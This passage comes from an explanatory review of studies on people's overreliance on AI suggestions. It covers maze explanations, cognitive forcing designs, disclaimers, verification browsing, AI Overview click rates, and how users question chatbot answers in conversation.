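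The results for easier mazes are less certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the red path made no difference on easy mazes, but the range around their estimate is so wide that the path could have helped or harmed a great deal. The estimates still fall steadily as the mazes get harder, as the effort account predicts.

A small follow-up made the errors still more obvious. For 16 people, the red line stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. For another 15, it turned blue beyond the wall. None of these 15 accepted a wrong exit, but each saw only three wrong suggestions, so this result is based on 45 decisions.

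Larger rewards also reduced overreliance in the maze experiment, where the better-paid mazes could add up to $4 to a participant's earnings, as much as the base payment. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, a bonus that could double people's hourly pay did not reduce overreliance. The tasks may explain the different results, since anyone patient enough can solve a maze but extra effort may not settle a disputed fact. The maze participants also worked at both rates, which made the difference in pay easy to notice.

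The last study estimated how much people would give up for an explanation. Seventy-six people chose repeatedly between 100 credits with a suggestion alone and fewer credits with a suggestion and an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for the red path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the red path than for written directions. At the study's exchange rate, 19 credits were worth about 2 cents. These choices fit the effort account, though people may also have paid for the path because it made the work more pleasant.

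### From mazes to chatbots

The red path let users see the error without trusting the AI or needing other information, because the path was complete and the walls were on the screen. Few chatbot explanations can be checked this way. A paragraph about a drug may omit the fact that would expose the mistake, and a reader who can't follow an integral gains little from seeing it worked out.

Some displays make answers easier to check. A quotation beside a claim lets the reader compare the two, and numbers colour-matched to those in a word problem allow a similar comparison. The blue line is harder to imitate because the software had to detect the collision with the wall before marking it. Vasconcelos, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), says that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much easier than doing the task,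 and that "maybe we need to build some".

An explanation can also lead users to check less, as the step-level uncertainty diagram did in the medical experiment. Reading the diagram may have seemed an easier way to check than opening a source.

The maze results therefore support the claim that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to see, which is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only perfect explanations, in a low-stakes game that some participants enjoyed.

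### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes an answer slower or harder to accept so that people think about the decision. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 Mechanical Turk workers. One made people answer before seeing the AI's advice, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

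Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. Two comparison designs showed this advice immediately, and one of them added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. In another condition, participants worked without AI.

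| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient picked, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong pick | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found it complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, from 64% to 48%, and more than tripled the share of correct picks when the AI was wrong. But people without AI did much better on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Adding a confidence percentage to immediate advice also made no significant difference.

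Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can estimate from the totals that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 points when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancel out when the AI is right 75% of the time. By these rough figures, forcing would reduce the number of correct picks if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time.

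Buçinca and colleagues report that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were not significant. However, participants who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

The dislike was clearest among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking. They trusted the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use them. They also gained the most. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that had both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

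A company that adds such friction may lose users to a competitor that does not. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, says in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that doctors or lawyers may accept the extra work, but that consumers usually abandon systems that require it. People who wanted a quick answer similarly resisted the coaching chatbot.

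### Warnings and unstated answers

Later experiments tested gentler interventions with language models. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* gave 400 people two hard LSAT problems and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Everyone answered alone first, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. The comparison group saw plain advice. The other groups saw advice with the word highlighting described earlier, advice with a disclaimer urging them to verify the answer, or advice that implied an answer without stating it.

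The interventions reduced overreliance, but people also made less use of good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT problems. Advice that left the answer unstated helped people keep their own answer when it was better, but took significantly longer to read. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they did so correctly. Everyone, including the comparison group, answered before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment measured what the displays add to it.

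In another experiment, cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the general warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. The review found that descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task. This difference fits the effort account, because people can use a specific warning to check where errors are most likely, while a general one applies equally to every answer and makes none of them easier to check.

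### Which pages people open

Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment relied partly on participants' own reports of searching the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) instead had 199 people install a browser extension that recorded the pages they opened. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and half of those answers were wrong. A button beneath the chatbot opened Google results for the question, so a first check took one click.

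Even so, 63 people opened no ordinary web page for any question, while 82 opened at least one for each of the six. Only 54 opened pages for some questions but not others, yet 115 people described checking only some answers in their written comments. Some of them may have checked only with other AI tools, which the researchers counted separately.

People were no more likely to open web pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened pages more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief was a poor guide and also led them to reject right answers. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer pages. The researchers measured trust after the task, however, so some people may have reported low trust because their checks had turned up errors.

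Opening more web pages did not predict more correct answers, probably in large part because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. Someone who checked could easily find a page supporting the wrong answer. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, and the answer marked correct was 2009, based on a decision in France. The researchers note that the choice depends on how one reads the question.

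People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting such tools as an alternative way to verify answers. But when a person opened more AI pages than usual for a question, they were no more accurate on it. The people who used several tools may have been better at this kind of task.

Participants opened only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited through the chatbot's own links. They preferred to run a new search, perhaps because the search button was convenient. A designer who counted only clicks on cited sources would have missed nearly all of this checking.

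Half of the participants saw answers written in a friendly, enthusiastic tone with emojis. This tone roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreeing with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong, but the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.03, against 0.057 for right ones). The friendly tone did not change how often people checked.

The extension also limits what can be concluded from the study. Most people who began the survey dropped out after learning they would have to install it, so those who stayed may not be typical. Participants could have searched in another browser window, and the extension did not record what they read. They may also have checked more than they normally would because they could see a search button and knew that their browsing was being recorded.

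### Clicks on AI Overviews

Records of ordinary browsing show much less use of sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 900 US adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center record their browsing in March 2025. The participants made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

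| Next action after a results page | With AI Overview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences in the last two rows remained significant after the researchers accounted for the queries' wording and length and for differences between people. But the overviews may not have caused them, because an overview may appear more often for questions that a short answer can settle, such as the boiling point of a liquid.

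The 1% figure may also be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a different overview or none at all. Correcting for both problems would probably still leave a low rate.

A low click rate does not by itself show that users rely too much on overviews. Someone looking up an actor's name has little to gain from opening a source, and someone who doubts an answer may click an ordinary result or search again. But if an overview is wrong, very few of its readers will see a correction on the cited page.

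### How users question answers in conversation

Users can also check an answer by replying to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to release theirs. A language model classified each reply. Replies that asked for a source, grounds or confirmation counted as checking, those that disputed or corrected the answer counted as challenging, and those that simply carried on the conversation counted as accepting.

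Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, they questioned at least 71% of such answers. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks, so the high rate may reflect the kind of task or poor answers as well as cautious users.

The chatbot's responses were only weakly related to what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to check it and about 4% more likely to challenge it, relative to accepting it. Visible reasoning was more strongly associated with challenging than with checking in ShareChat, and the reverse was true in WildChat. The two collections differ in their users, models and formats, so neither pattern establishes a general effect of showing reasoning.

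Biswas and Lin also detected wording that invoked research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the answers, but found a web address in only 1.33%. Their word lists overcount such wording: in a small manual check, only about two thirds of the detected cases were genuine. Users may also have seen some links that are missing from the saved records. Even allowing for the false detections, answers appealed to authority far more often than they included a saved link.

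One person reviewed a sample of the replies the model had labelled as checking or challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. Nobody measured how many such replies the model missed, so the true rate of scrutiny could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

Asking a chatbot a follow-up question may not protect a user from its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. People who left more of the errors in their final work tended to copy whole passages and return repeatedly to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false information. People who let fewer errors through read the task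 carefully first and edited what they pasted.

In the conversation records, such a follow-up question would count as scrutiny, although the user still got the error. Other users have doubts that they never type. The records do not show clicks on sources or searches in another window, and the analysis leaves out any answer the user did not reply to, including the last one before a user leaves, perhaps to act on it or to look elsewhere. Someone who asks about a drug dose, then asks about side effects and then phones a pharmacist would appear to have accepted the dose.
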